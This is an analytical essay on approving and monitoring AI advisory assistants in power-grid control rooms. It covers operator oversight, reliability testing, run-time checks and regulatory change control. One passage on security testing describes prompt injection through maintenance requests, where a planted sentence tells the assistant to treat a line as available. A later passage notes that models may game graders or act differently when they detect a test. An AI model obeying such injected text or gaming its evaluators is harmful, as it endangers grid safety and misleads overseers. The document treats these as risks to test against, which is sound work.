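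Operators also need something to check the advice against. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission control room. It offers several plans for relieving congestion and leaves the operator in full control. Comparing plans probably takes more thought than approving one, but it would not reveal an error that all the plans shared, such as wrongly assuming that line B was in service.

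### Losing track and losing skill

*Situational awareness* means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Operators build it partly by reading alarms and looking things up. If an assistant does this for them and presents only a conclusion, they may lose that awareness without noticing and then have little to check the conclusion against. FirstEnergy's operators lost it in 2003 because their alarm software had stopped, but an assistant could cause a milder loss while working normally.

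*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) models the situational awareness of nuclear plant operators using 212 reports of operating events from 2007 to 2021. Of the model's 11 factors, stress and training quality were the main drivers of lost awareness. The study inferred this statistically from the reports and did not test operators with AI assistants, but it suggests that operators' awareness may be poorest in an emergency, when they most need it to judge advice.

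Few experiments have tested AI advice with certified grid or nuclear operators, and the closest substitutes often use students. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) put 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The researchers split them into four groups of 23 and gave each group different support, which for one group included an AI decision-support system. A grid regulator could copy the design but would need to repeat it with certified dispatchers, who have habits and experience that students lack.

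*Loss of skill* happens more slowly. The best-known recent evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. Doctors there still did some examinations without it, so researchers could compare unassisted examinations before and after the AI was introduced. According to The ASCO Post, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

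Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. But the study was observational, and the doctors' workload also rose, which could explain some of the drop. They did 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and 1,382 in the three months after, including 734 with AI.

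The senior author, Yuichi Mori, also suggested that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. Those trials found that doctors detected more adenomas with AI than without it, but regular use of AI may already have weakened the doctors' unassisted work. A trial of a control-room assistant could overstate the assistant's benefit in the same way if the comparison group consisted of operators who normally worked with it.

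Operators' loss of skill matters both when the assistant is unavailable and when it is working. Checking a switching plan takes much the same skill as writing one, so a company that relies on the assistant to write its plans may gradually weaken the review it describes to its regulator.

### How many errors get through

The number of wrong recommendations that pass review is the total number of recommendations, multiplied by the assistant's error rate, multiplied by the share of errors that operators miss. For 10,000 recommendations:

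| Assistant's error rate | Wrong recommendations | Share operators catch | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10 | None | 10 |

If operators catch 90% of the assistant's errors, their review has the same effect as making the assistant ten times more accurate, but if they catch 50%, it has the effect of making it only twice as accurate. A regulator that assumed 90% when the true figure was 50% would let through five times as many errors as it intended, and the assistant's error rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.2% to compensate. At the 62% catch rate estimated from the trial in Pakistan, 38 of every 100 errors would get through, although that trial tested doctors reading written cases, so it is only a rough guide to how dispatchers would perform.

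### Mistakes that people and software share

Testing the operator and the assistant separately gives a sound estimate of the benefit of review only if their errors are independent, meaning that the operator is no more likely to be wrong in the cases where the assistant is. If that holds, and the assistant is wrong in 1% of cases and an operator working alone is wrong in 10%, multiplying the two rates shows that both will be wrong in only 0.1%.

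A licensed operator's review is often a doubtful safeguard against an AI assistant's errors. Unusual network conditions may confuse both the operator and the assistant, and both may rely on the same out-of-date outage list. The operator also usually sees the assistant's recommendation before deciding, so the assistant's error can cause the operator's.

Shared errors also make improvements to the assistant less valuable than they look. Suppose that 50 of its 100 wrong recommendations are obvious, and operators catch 49 of them. The other 50 come from an outage list that operators also trust, and they catch only ten, so 41 errors pass in total. If the vendor then fixes all the obvious errors, the assistant's error rate halves, but 40 errors still pass.

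A vendor or transmission company that wants credit for human review should report the catch rate separately for different kinds of error, especially missing or out-of-date data, because a single average would hide the differences.

### When the override is the mistake

Operators can also reject good advice. Of the 10,000 recommendations in the example, 9,900 are sound. If operators catch 90 of the 100 wrong ones but also reject 1% of the sound ones, they lose 99 sound recommendations to stop 90 wrong ones. This may still be worthwhile if a needless rejection delays work by a few minutes and a bad switching sequence cuts off part of a city, but a delay of a few minutes can also do harm when a line is overloading.

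This problem becomes more serious as the tool improves relative to the person. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 that showed signs of this. Doctors with access to a language model did barely better than doctors with conventional resources, while the model alone scored well above both groups. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported in *Science* that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency department cases (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

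Microsoft reported a much larger gap in *Science* that October, in work it announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a simulated panel of medical experts. It selects questions about the patient's history, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

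*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a comparison of Microsoft's MAI-DxO with physicians on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second group of cases closer to an emergency department's everyday work. On the complex cases, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

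If a physician with those scores always replaced the system's answer with their own, accuracy on the complex cases would fall from 83% to 36%. Real physicians would probably do better, because recognising a good diagnosis is easier than thinking of one. But their review could improve the result only in the 17% of cases the system got wrong, and could make it worse in the other 83%.

The simulation was simpler than hospital work in several ways. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The doctor or the AI starts with a short summary and requests details from a "gatekeeper", a language model that holds the case file and reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that isn't in the original record, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Every case has a known answer, and nobody has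 to examine a patient or notice that one is getting worse.

The study therefore provides strong evidence that the system can gather information and reach a diagnosis in difficult written cases, but it doesn't show that patients would do better. Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not with the specialist teams that would normally see such patients, and did not test physicians working with the system. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently.

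No comparable study shows an AI assistant outperforming certified dispatchers in an emergency. But regulators shouldn't assume that giving a human the final say always improves safety. When an operator and a well-tested assistant disagree and there is time, a rule could require a quick independent check, such as a power-flow study with current outage data. The check could confirm an operator's suspicion that line B was out or show that the operator had misread the alarms.

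### What a regulator could require

The most useful requirement would be to test operators and the assistant together. Certified operators would handle the same simulated emergencies with and without the assistant, on the displays they normally use. The assistant's recommendations would also be scored separately. The operators working without it should include some who don't use it regularly, to avoid the problem Mori described. The results would have to include sound advice operators rejected as well as bad advice they accepted. Until a company has such results, a cautious regulator would give it no credit for operator review and require the error rate in the table's last row.

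Existing training programmes could include these tests. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) evaluates AI agents within a regulated assessment framework for air traffic control. This evaluation measures the agents' own competence, but similar simulator sessions could test a controller and an AI assistant working together.

A regulator could also require a company to show that operators have time to review recommendations. The company would measure in a simulator how long a proper check takes for each kind of recommendation, and count review as a safeguard only where real events leave at least that long. Records of approval times would help an auditor find inadequate reviews, since an operator who approves a switching sequence three seconds after it appears has not looked at the outage schedule.

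*Seeded errors*, wrong recommendations that testers plant on purpose, would show whether operators remain alert after the initial tests. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether screeners notice. Control rooms should confine seeded errors to simulators, or to routine work where the system reveals them before anyone can act on them. A test does not need many seeded errors to be informative. Operators who catch only 90% of them would have less than a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, assuming that each catch is independent. A company that used only five a year would learn very little.

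Operators would also need regular practice without the assistant. Aviation faced the same problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have their pilots fly manually more often. Nobody knows how much practice a dispatcher would need, but the drop in Poland appeared within three months, so an annual refresher may not be enough. A company could schedule some quiet shifts without the assistant and use a simulator to practice for emergencies.

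Finally, a regulator could require operators to earn a separate rating for each assistant they use. Pilots already need a separate rating for each type of large aircraft, and a reactor operator's licence covers specific controls. To earn the rating, an operator would learn which data the assistant reads, which tasks it is not approved for and how it has failed before, then pass a simulator test in which the assistant gives both good and bad advice. This would take training time that small control rooms might struggle to spare, and changes to the assistant could make parts of the training obsolete. A general course in AI would take less time, but 20 hours of one did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. Training for the assistant in the invented case could include a plan that routes power over a line under maintenance, with the outage shown only on another screen.

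## What an assistant would have to prove, and what tests can show

If a regulator gives little credit for an operator's review, most of the evidence has to be about the assistant itself. For the hypothetical control-room assistant, someone would have to write down what it may do, what could go wrong, how often each error is tolerable and what tests show about those errors. Testing can settle much of this, but no feasible amount can show that software almost never fails. An approval therefore also has to limit the harm a failure can do.

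### The safety case

Engineers in several hazardous industries organise such evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting from explicit claims, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

The main claim for the assistant might be that this version, in this control room, will cause a harmful action in no more than one of every 10,000 emergencies. Smaller claims would support it, for example that the assistant always has current outage data and rarely recommends equipment that is out of service. Laying the argument out like this makes gaps easier to see. If the only evidence for the claim about outage data is the vendor's design drawing, an assessor can tell that nobody tested the connection.

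A company that writes its own safety case has a reason to choose claims it can prove. The assessor should therefore supply a list of hazards that the case must address, and the company should decide before testing what it will do if the results are inconclusive. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) applied the second rule to the analysis of an aircraft wing spar. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough did not meet the standard Tan had set in advance. The design therefore did not pass on those criteria, and the question was left to an engineer's judgement.

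### Permitted tasks and operating domain

The evidence file begins with a list of the tasks the assistant is allowed to do. For this assistant, these might be finding procedures, summarising alarms, and recommending switching and redispatch after a single line trips. Since operators can type anything into it, testers would also have to request tasks that are not on the list and check that it refuses.

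The next item is the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the company may use the assistant. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, define a domain by its parameters, their allowed ranges and how they affect one another. For a control room, the parameters could include total demand, the number of lines out of service and the age of the outage data. Experts can usually set the ranges, but the relationships are much harder to specify, because the number of outages a network can tolerate depends on which lines are out and how hot it is. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the domain from recorded data instead, but a grid company's records contain few emergencies, so a domain built that way might exclude the conditions in which operators most want help.

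A 2022 storm shows how far real conditions can exceed what designers expected. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes it from inside PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM's tools and procedures were designed for one possible failure overloading one piece of equipment. During the storm, operators faced 16 transmission outages, ten possible further failures and several limits at once. PJM directed a utility to cut power to some customers to prevent a cascade of failures.

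The company would need a monitor to detect when conditions leave the domain. The monitor could be a simple program that counts outages, checks the age of each data feed and blocks recommendations when a value is out of range. In the invented case, the monitor would have blocked the plan to use line B if it had found no working link to the outage schedule.

### An acceptable rate for each error

Overall accuracy is too broad a measure, because errors differ so much in the harm they do. A regulator can work out an acceptable rate for each kind of error from the harm it would cause. Suppose 100 control rooms use the assistant and each has ten emergencies a year, or 1,000 a year in all. If the regulator will accept one harmful action caused by the assistant every ten years, the limit is one in 10,000 emergencies. If a safeguard behind the assistant has been shown to stop nine errors in ten, the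 assistant itself may make a harmful error in one of every 1,000 emergencies.

The rates below are illustrations of what a company and its regulator might agree.

| Harmful error | Likely effect | Highest acceptable rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends equipment that is out of service | Overload, possibly loss of supply | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Recommends a plan when essential data are missing | The same, with no warning to the operator | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
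| Leaves an important alarm out of a summary | Operator misjudges the situation | 1 in 300 | 900 |
| Quotes a procedure that is no longer in force | Wrong step, which the operator may notice | 1 in 100 | 300 |

The company should also measure how often its staff make the same errors without the assistant. Walter and colleagues say that PJM's manual review of outage tickets to find new equipment about to go live is error-prone and time-consuming. An assistant that makes some mistakes could still be an improvement, but nobody can tell without that baseline.

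### What a clean test proves

The trial numbers in the table come from a short calculation. Suppose the assistant gets through *n* test emergencies without once recommending unavailable equipment. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

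(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an assistant completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is one in 1,000, because an assistant with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Thirty clean trials, which might look impressive in a sales demonstration, are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

If the tool fails once, the vendor can continue the test but would need about 4,700 trials in total to establish the same bound. If the vendor fixes the fault instead, it has to start counting again, because the fix may have introduced a new one. The formula also assumes a fixed configuration and independent trials, so 3,000 rewordings of the same 50 emergencies count as much closer to 50 trials than to 3,000.

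For the most critical software, demonstrating reliability through testing alone would take too long. The limit for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that software meets that limit takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

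Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no earlier opinion of a program should conclude after watching it run for *t* hours without failing. Their answer is that it has an even chance of running for another *t* hours. To expect a billion hours on those terms, the observer must already have seen a billion. (This is less than three billion because even odds are a weaker standard than a 95% bound.)

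Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the common faults show up first. In one set of test data, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. A vendor's good track record also adds little confidence in a new product. If all ten of a vendor's earlier products met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumes the new product is similar to the old ones.

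A company can still measure more modest rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least some meaningful cases, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli themselves describe an exception that suits an advisory tool. The number of cases the software handles matters more than the hours it runs, so testers can cover a long period quickly if cases are rare in service and fast to simulate. Their flight computer receives ten inputs a second. A system with the same reliability target that received one input a month would need 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second, instead of a million years.

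A control room that handles ten emergencies a year would need 300 years to handle 3,000. A simulator could run them all in 100 hours at two minutes each. Butler and Finelli warn that judging whether each answer is correct can take longer than producing it, but a power-flow program could do much of the checking.

### Why emergencies are the hardest cases

A failure rate from a simulator predicts the rate in service only if the simulated cases resemble the real ones and occur in similar proportions. This is fairly easy for routine work, because a control room produces plenty of examples, but emergencies are rare. If one request in 1,000 concerns an emergency, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three, so the assistant could pass all 3,000 and still fail in more than 60% of emergencies.

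Testers therefore have to include far more emergencies than occur in practice and report the results for each kind separately. Even then, there may be few tests of each kind. If only 30 of 3,000 test emergencies involve an out-of-date outage list, a perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10% in those cases. A company worried about line B would want thousands of scenarios with a line under maintenance, including some where the outage data is late, some where it is missing and some where two sources disagree.

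Real emergencies are better evidence, but they accumulate slowly. A hundred control rooms would take three years to collect 3,000, and these would all test the same assistant only if the vendor left it unchanged throughout. If the vendor replaced the model every month, each version would be used in about 83 emergencies. No failures in 83 emergencies would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3.6%.

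Simulation is also limited by what the scenario writers can imagine. Engineers can take past disturbances, vary the demand, the weather and the lines out of service, and generate combinations automatically, but they will still leave out whatever nobody thought of. I expect few scenario libraries from before 2022 contained anything like PJM's storm.

### Putting a check behind the assistant

The main answer to this limit is to rely less on the assistant. The company restricts what the assistant can do and adds a *run-time check*, a separate, simpler program that tests each output against fixed limits before anyone can act on it. In *Grid-Mind* (2026), a research example, a language model interprets written requests to connect new power sources to the grid, but every approval or rejection is based on a simulation that checks for violated limits.

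In the invented case, the check would be a power-flow calculation that rejects any action causing an overload. Suppose line C can carry 500 megawatts and is carrying 540 after line A trips. If line B is in service, the assistant's plan would reduce the load on line C to 450 megawatts, so the check would pass it. If line B is out, the second power station's extra output would have to travel over line C, raising its load to 600 megawatts. The check would reject the plan before the operator saw it.

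Screening the assistant's plans with a conventional check makes the overall claim much easier to support. If the assistant recommends a bad plan once in 1,000 emergencies and the check misses one bad plan in 100, a bad plan reaches the operator once in 100,000 emergencies, provided the two failures are independent. A conventional check is also easier to test than the assistant. For a network of 400 lines, engineers could run it against every possible single outage and all 79,800 pairs, and they could read its code.

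A vendor may propose a second language model as the check, which would be cheaper to build. The second model may catch some errors, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence that both are right. Butler and Finelli describe a decades-old experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 separate versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Language models seem to have a similar weakness. Tan cites research on more than 350 of them that found substantially correlated errors, and the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

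### When the check has the wrong outage data

The power-flow check works only if its input data shows that line B is out. If it takes the list of available lines from the assistant, or if both use the same out-of-date schedule, it will calculate 450 megawatts and pass the plan. The two errors then have the same cause, so the true figure for this kind of error stays at one in 1,000, however carefully engineers tested the calculation.

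The check should therefore get its data separately, from the control system's live measurements. These help identify lines that have tripped, but an open breaker and zero flow look much the same whether a line is available or under maintenance with a crew on it. Only the maintenance records distinguish the two, so the check would also need to reject any plan that uses a line unless a current record confirms that the line is available. The check would then reject some sound plans on days when the schedule feed was down, and testers should count those rejections too.

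The rules may also be incomplete. Tan distinguishes between applying a written rule correctly and having a rule that covers everything engineers require. A program that looks only for overloaded lines may pass a plan that leaves the city's voltage too low. If it checks only the final state of the network, it may approve a plan even though the third of five switching steps would overload something. And because it checks only the plans it receives, it can't detect when the assistant recommends nothing but should have warned the operator.

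### Testing against attackers

Security needs different tests, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. A fault that affects one request in ten million is negligible in ordinary use but may be all an attacker needs. Trials without failures are therefore weak evidence of security, and testers have to attack the assistant deliberately.

An attacker could reach the assistant through the outage schedule, because it reads maintenance requests written by equipment owners outside the company. A tester could add a sentence to a request instructing the assistant to treat the line as available, a technique known as *prompt injection*. Other tests would try to extract confidential network data through cleverly worded questions, which Walter and colleagues list among PJM's main cybersecurity concerns. Testers could also try to corrupt the data that a model learns from. Some attacks will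 probably succeed, so the file should also show that the assistant has no way to operate a breaker and that the check does not accept instructions from the assistant.

### Running it without effect on operations

In a *shadow trial*, the assistant receives live data while operators work as usual without seeing its output. Engineers later compare its recommendations with what the operators did. There may be several good ways to reduce the load on a line, so a difference doesn't prove the assistant wrong. Engineers would have to run both plans through a power-flow study of the network as it was at that moment.

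A three-month trial in a typical control room would include two or three emergencies, far too few to measure how well the assistant performs in them. It would be much more useful for finding faulty connections. Testers could ask the assistant each day whether each of 200 lines was in service and compare its answers with the maintenance records, which would give them 18,000 answers after 90 days. The answers would not be independent, because one broken feed could spoil hundreds at once. Even so, a shadow trial might well have revealed on the first morning that nobody had connected the assistant to the schedule.

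The next stage is to let operators see the advice. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a control room at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The assistant would go through laboratory tests, then a pilot in which it could read data but not control anything. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The team would record the operators' workload, their trust in the assistant, and how long diagnosis took with and without it. Later versions could offer a few pre-approved commands, which the operator would preview and confirm. Separate software would block any command that the equipment's state made unsafe.

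Under the proposal, experts would also give each procedure in the assistant's documents a period of validity and retire it when a new one replaced it, which addresses the last error in the table. Operators' ratings are less reliable evidence, since an operator who doesn't know about an outage will mark a plan that ignores it as correct. A mistake at CERN loses physics data, but a mistake on a power grid can do more harm, so a grid company would need stricter limits before moving from advice to commands.

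### What current tests of assistants show

Researchers have begun to test language models on power-engineering tasks, but none of the results would fill in the table above. *PowerBench* (2026) uses synthetic data to test how well models retrieve information about electrical equipment and reason from it. Leading models did reasonably well on tasks that involved one device but struggled with analysis across several. Many failures came after the model had retrieved the evidence it needed. Proof that the assistant received line B's outage record would therefore not be enough to show that it would use the record correctly.

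*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) offers a better template for an approval test. The model inspects a grid, chooses tools, looks for dangerous failures and proposes remedies, within limits on what it may do. A hidden program then recalculates whether the answer is physically valid, so the model gets no credit for a persuasive report. The first pilot covers only the search for dangerous pairs of outages, on variants of a standard test grid with 39 connection points, which is far smaller than a real control centre's network.

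Broader tests show how often models guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks them difficult factual questions in business, law, health, engineering and other fields. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that always admitted ignorance would score zero. The figures for autumn 2026 come from that page and from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

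| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

These are not overall error rates. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Even the most accurate model can therefore often guess instead of declining to answer. The two results for Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that an approval should specify the effort setting as well as the model.

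The test measures recall of facts, whereas a control-room assistant should be reading current data, so these percentages don't predict how often the assistant would invent the status of a line. They are still a reason for a company to test what happens when the data are missing. Testers could disconnect the outage feed in 3,000 scenarios and count how often the assistant recommends a plan anyway. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards guessing, so an approval test should score "I have no current outage data" well above a confident mistake.

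### What should count as evidence

Benchmark scores are useful for choosing a model, but they should count for little in the safety case because they come from testing a general-purpose model, not the assistant a vendor built on it with its own data feeds and instructions. Public questions can also leak into training data. That does not seem to have distorted the guessing test, since net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. A regulator would still be wise to keep its emergency scenarios secret.

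Explanations belong in the file as an aid to operators, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence of sound advice, as it is in medicine. It can even make review worse. Tan cites an experiment in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, could eventually show whether a model used the outage record or ignored it. A regulator could accept such a signal as it would any other alarm, after testing how often it misses faults and how often it raises false alarms. Until then, interpretability is probably most useful for suggesting new scenarios to test. Many vendors could not use it even for that, because they have no access to the internals of the general-purpose model they build on.

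Behaviour in tests is the strongest evidence of the four, but it can also mislead, as it did with Epic's sepsis model. Language models may also have learned in training to satisfy whoever marks the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but it is a good reason to mark recommendations with a power-flow calculation and human experts rather than with another language model alone. Test emergencies should also reach the assistant through the same screens and data feeds as real ones, so that it has no obvious cue that it is being tested.

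### Monitoring in service

In the last part of the file, the company explains how it will find out that its evidence no longer holds. This can happen even if the software stays the same, because conditions change. Walter and colleagues note that average weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by 10.4% between March and May 2020, when pandemic restrictions changed how people used electricity. They found it hard to decide when a gradual decline in a model's performance calls for retraining or a return to the backup.

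A company can make that decision easier by setting its limits in advance. It would record every plan that the check rejects, every recommendation that an operator overrides and every period when a data feed is out of date. Rejected plans are especially useful because they reveal the assistant's errors before anyone is harmed. If the safety case assumes one unusable plan in 1,000 emergencies and the check rejects three in the first 100, the assumption is almost certainly wrong and the company should withdraw the assistant from that task.

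Someone has to read these records. PJM's volunteers built a model that forecast some of the power flows between PJM and its neighbours exceptionally well, and they planned to put it into use. PJM had to abandon the model because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it. An evidence file should name the people who will evaluate and maintain the assistant, and give them the authority to switch it off.

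## Keeping an approval valid when the software changes

The evidence behind an approval comes from testing one version of an assistant, with particular instructions and data feeds, on a particular network. Any of these can change the week after the approval. Medical, nuclear and grid regulators each have a way to decide which changes need a new review. Their methods differ mainly in who decides and whether anyone besides the vendor learns of the change.

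### What can change

The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. That works for a hip implant, but an AI assistant has more parts that can change, and different people control them. The developer of the general-purpose model can replace it, and the vendor can rewrite the *prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every question. For example, a vendor might add an instruction to be concise, and the assistant might then stop mentioning that its outage data is six hours old.

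In two more examples from Ampyx Cyber, a vendor turns on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years ago, and an employee connects an approved tool to a new data source. Either change may bypass the utility's normal change process. An administrator could also expand the assistant's permissions from only reading data to submitting commands.

Changes around the assistant can make it worse too. If the transmission company's new scheduling software marks a line under maintenance as "planned", where the old software wrote "out", the assistant might treat the line as available. Slow declines are especially easy to miss. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss is not a reportable event.

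### The FDA's plan for future changes

The maker of a cleared medical device normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker get some of those changes authorised in advance, along with the device. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The agency gave detailed advice for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version, under the same title, in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

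- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends to make and how the device should perform after them.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes pass marks that the maker sets beforehand.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

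A plan is only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission, such as the typical cases of retraining a model on more data of the same kind or accepting the same type of scan from another manufacturer's machine. The maker can document smaller changes in its quality system, while a new intended use is too large a change for a plan. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

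The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has updated its product under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The maker put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. It also compared the two versions within subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was no worse.

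Holding each version to the original targets prevents small losses in performance from adding up. If each version were instead allowed 5% more errors than the one before, an assistant updated every month could have an 80% higher error rate after a year without any update failing.

Makers have to follow their authorised plans. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that departing from a plan can violate US law by making a device "adulterated" or "misbranded", and that most changes to the plan itself need a new submission. The label should tell users that the device has a plan and, after each update, what changed.

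Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for only 43 (5.4%). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the 43 disclosed how the maker would notify users. Of those, 70% would change the labels or instructions, and only 33% would show a notice in the software's interface. A doctor could therefore use an updated device for some time without realising it had changed.

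The researchers could not identify what was holding makers back. One likely reason is that makers must know in advance what they will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says this is often impossible for innovative AI devices. In Europe, a significant change can require a new conformity assessment, and the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell devices whose models never change. The Commission's proposed reform would introduce change control plans there too. The EU AI Act already exempts changes that the provider defined beforehand, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

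This would be a particular problem for the vendor of a control-room assistant. The vendor probably knows it will want a newer general-purpose model within a year, but it can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. It could instead describe the tests that any replacement must pass. A grid regulator would have to decide whether that was specific enough, and should probably base its decision on how thorough the tests were.

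### Nuclear plants screen their own changes

Under 10 CFR 50.59, the company that holds a US nuclear plant's licence decides whether a change, such as a new pump or a revised procedure, needs the NRC's approval. It starts from the plant's *final safety analysis report*, which describes the equipment and procedures and analyses what could go wrong. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* defines a "change" as something the company adds, modifies or removes that affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work.

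The company must obtain a licence amendment first if the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence, or if it would do any of the following:

1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse;
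4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from those in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses in its safety analysis.

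If none of these applies, the company can make the change without asking the NRC for approval. It must keep a written evaluation that explains why it didn't need approval, and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months.

Two parts of the rule would suit an AI assistant. First, the report's procedures include the actions that operators are assumed to take and how quickly they take them, so a tool that altered either could count as a change even if it controlled no equipment. Second, the sixth criterion is useful because a new model might make fewer mistakes overall but also make one that nobody has analysed.

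"More than minimal" is harder to apply. Engineers can often use the records of similar pumps to estimate how a new pump will affect the plant, but a model released last week has no such record. The company would need test results to complete the evaluation honestly. The rule also treats earlier changes as part of the report, so the point of comparison moves with each change. A series of minimal increases could add up, which the original targets in Fibresolve's plan are meant to prevent.

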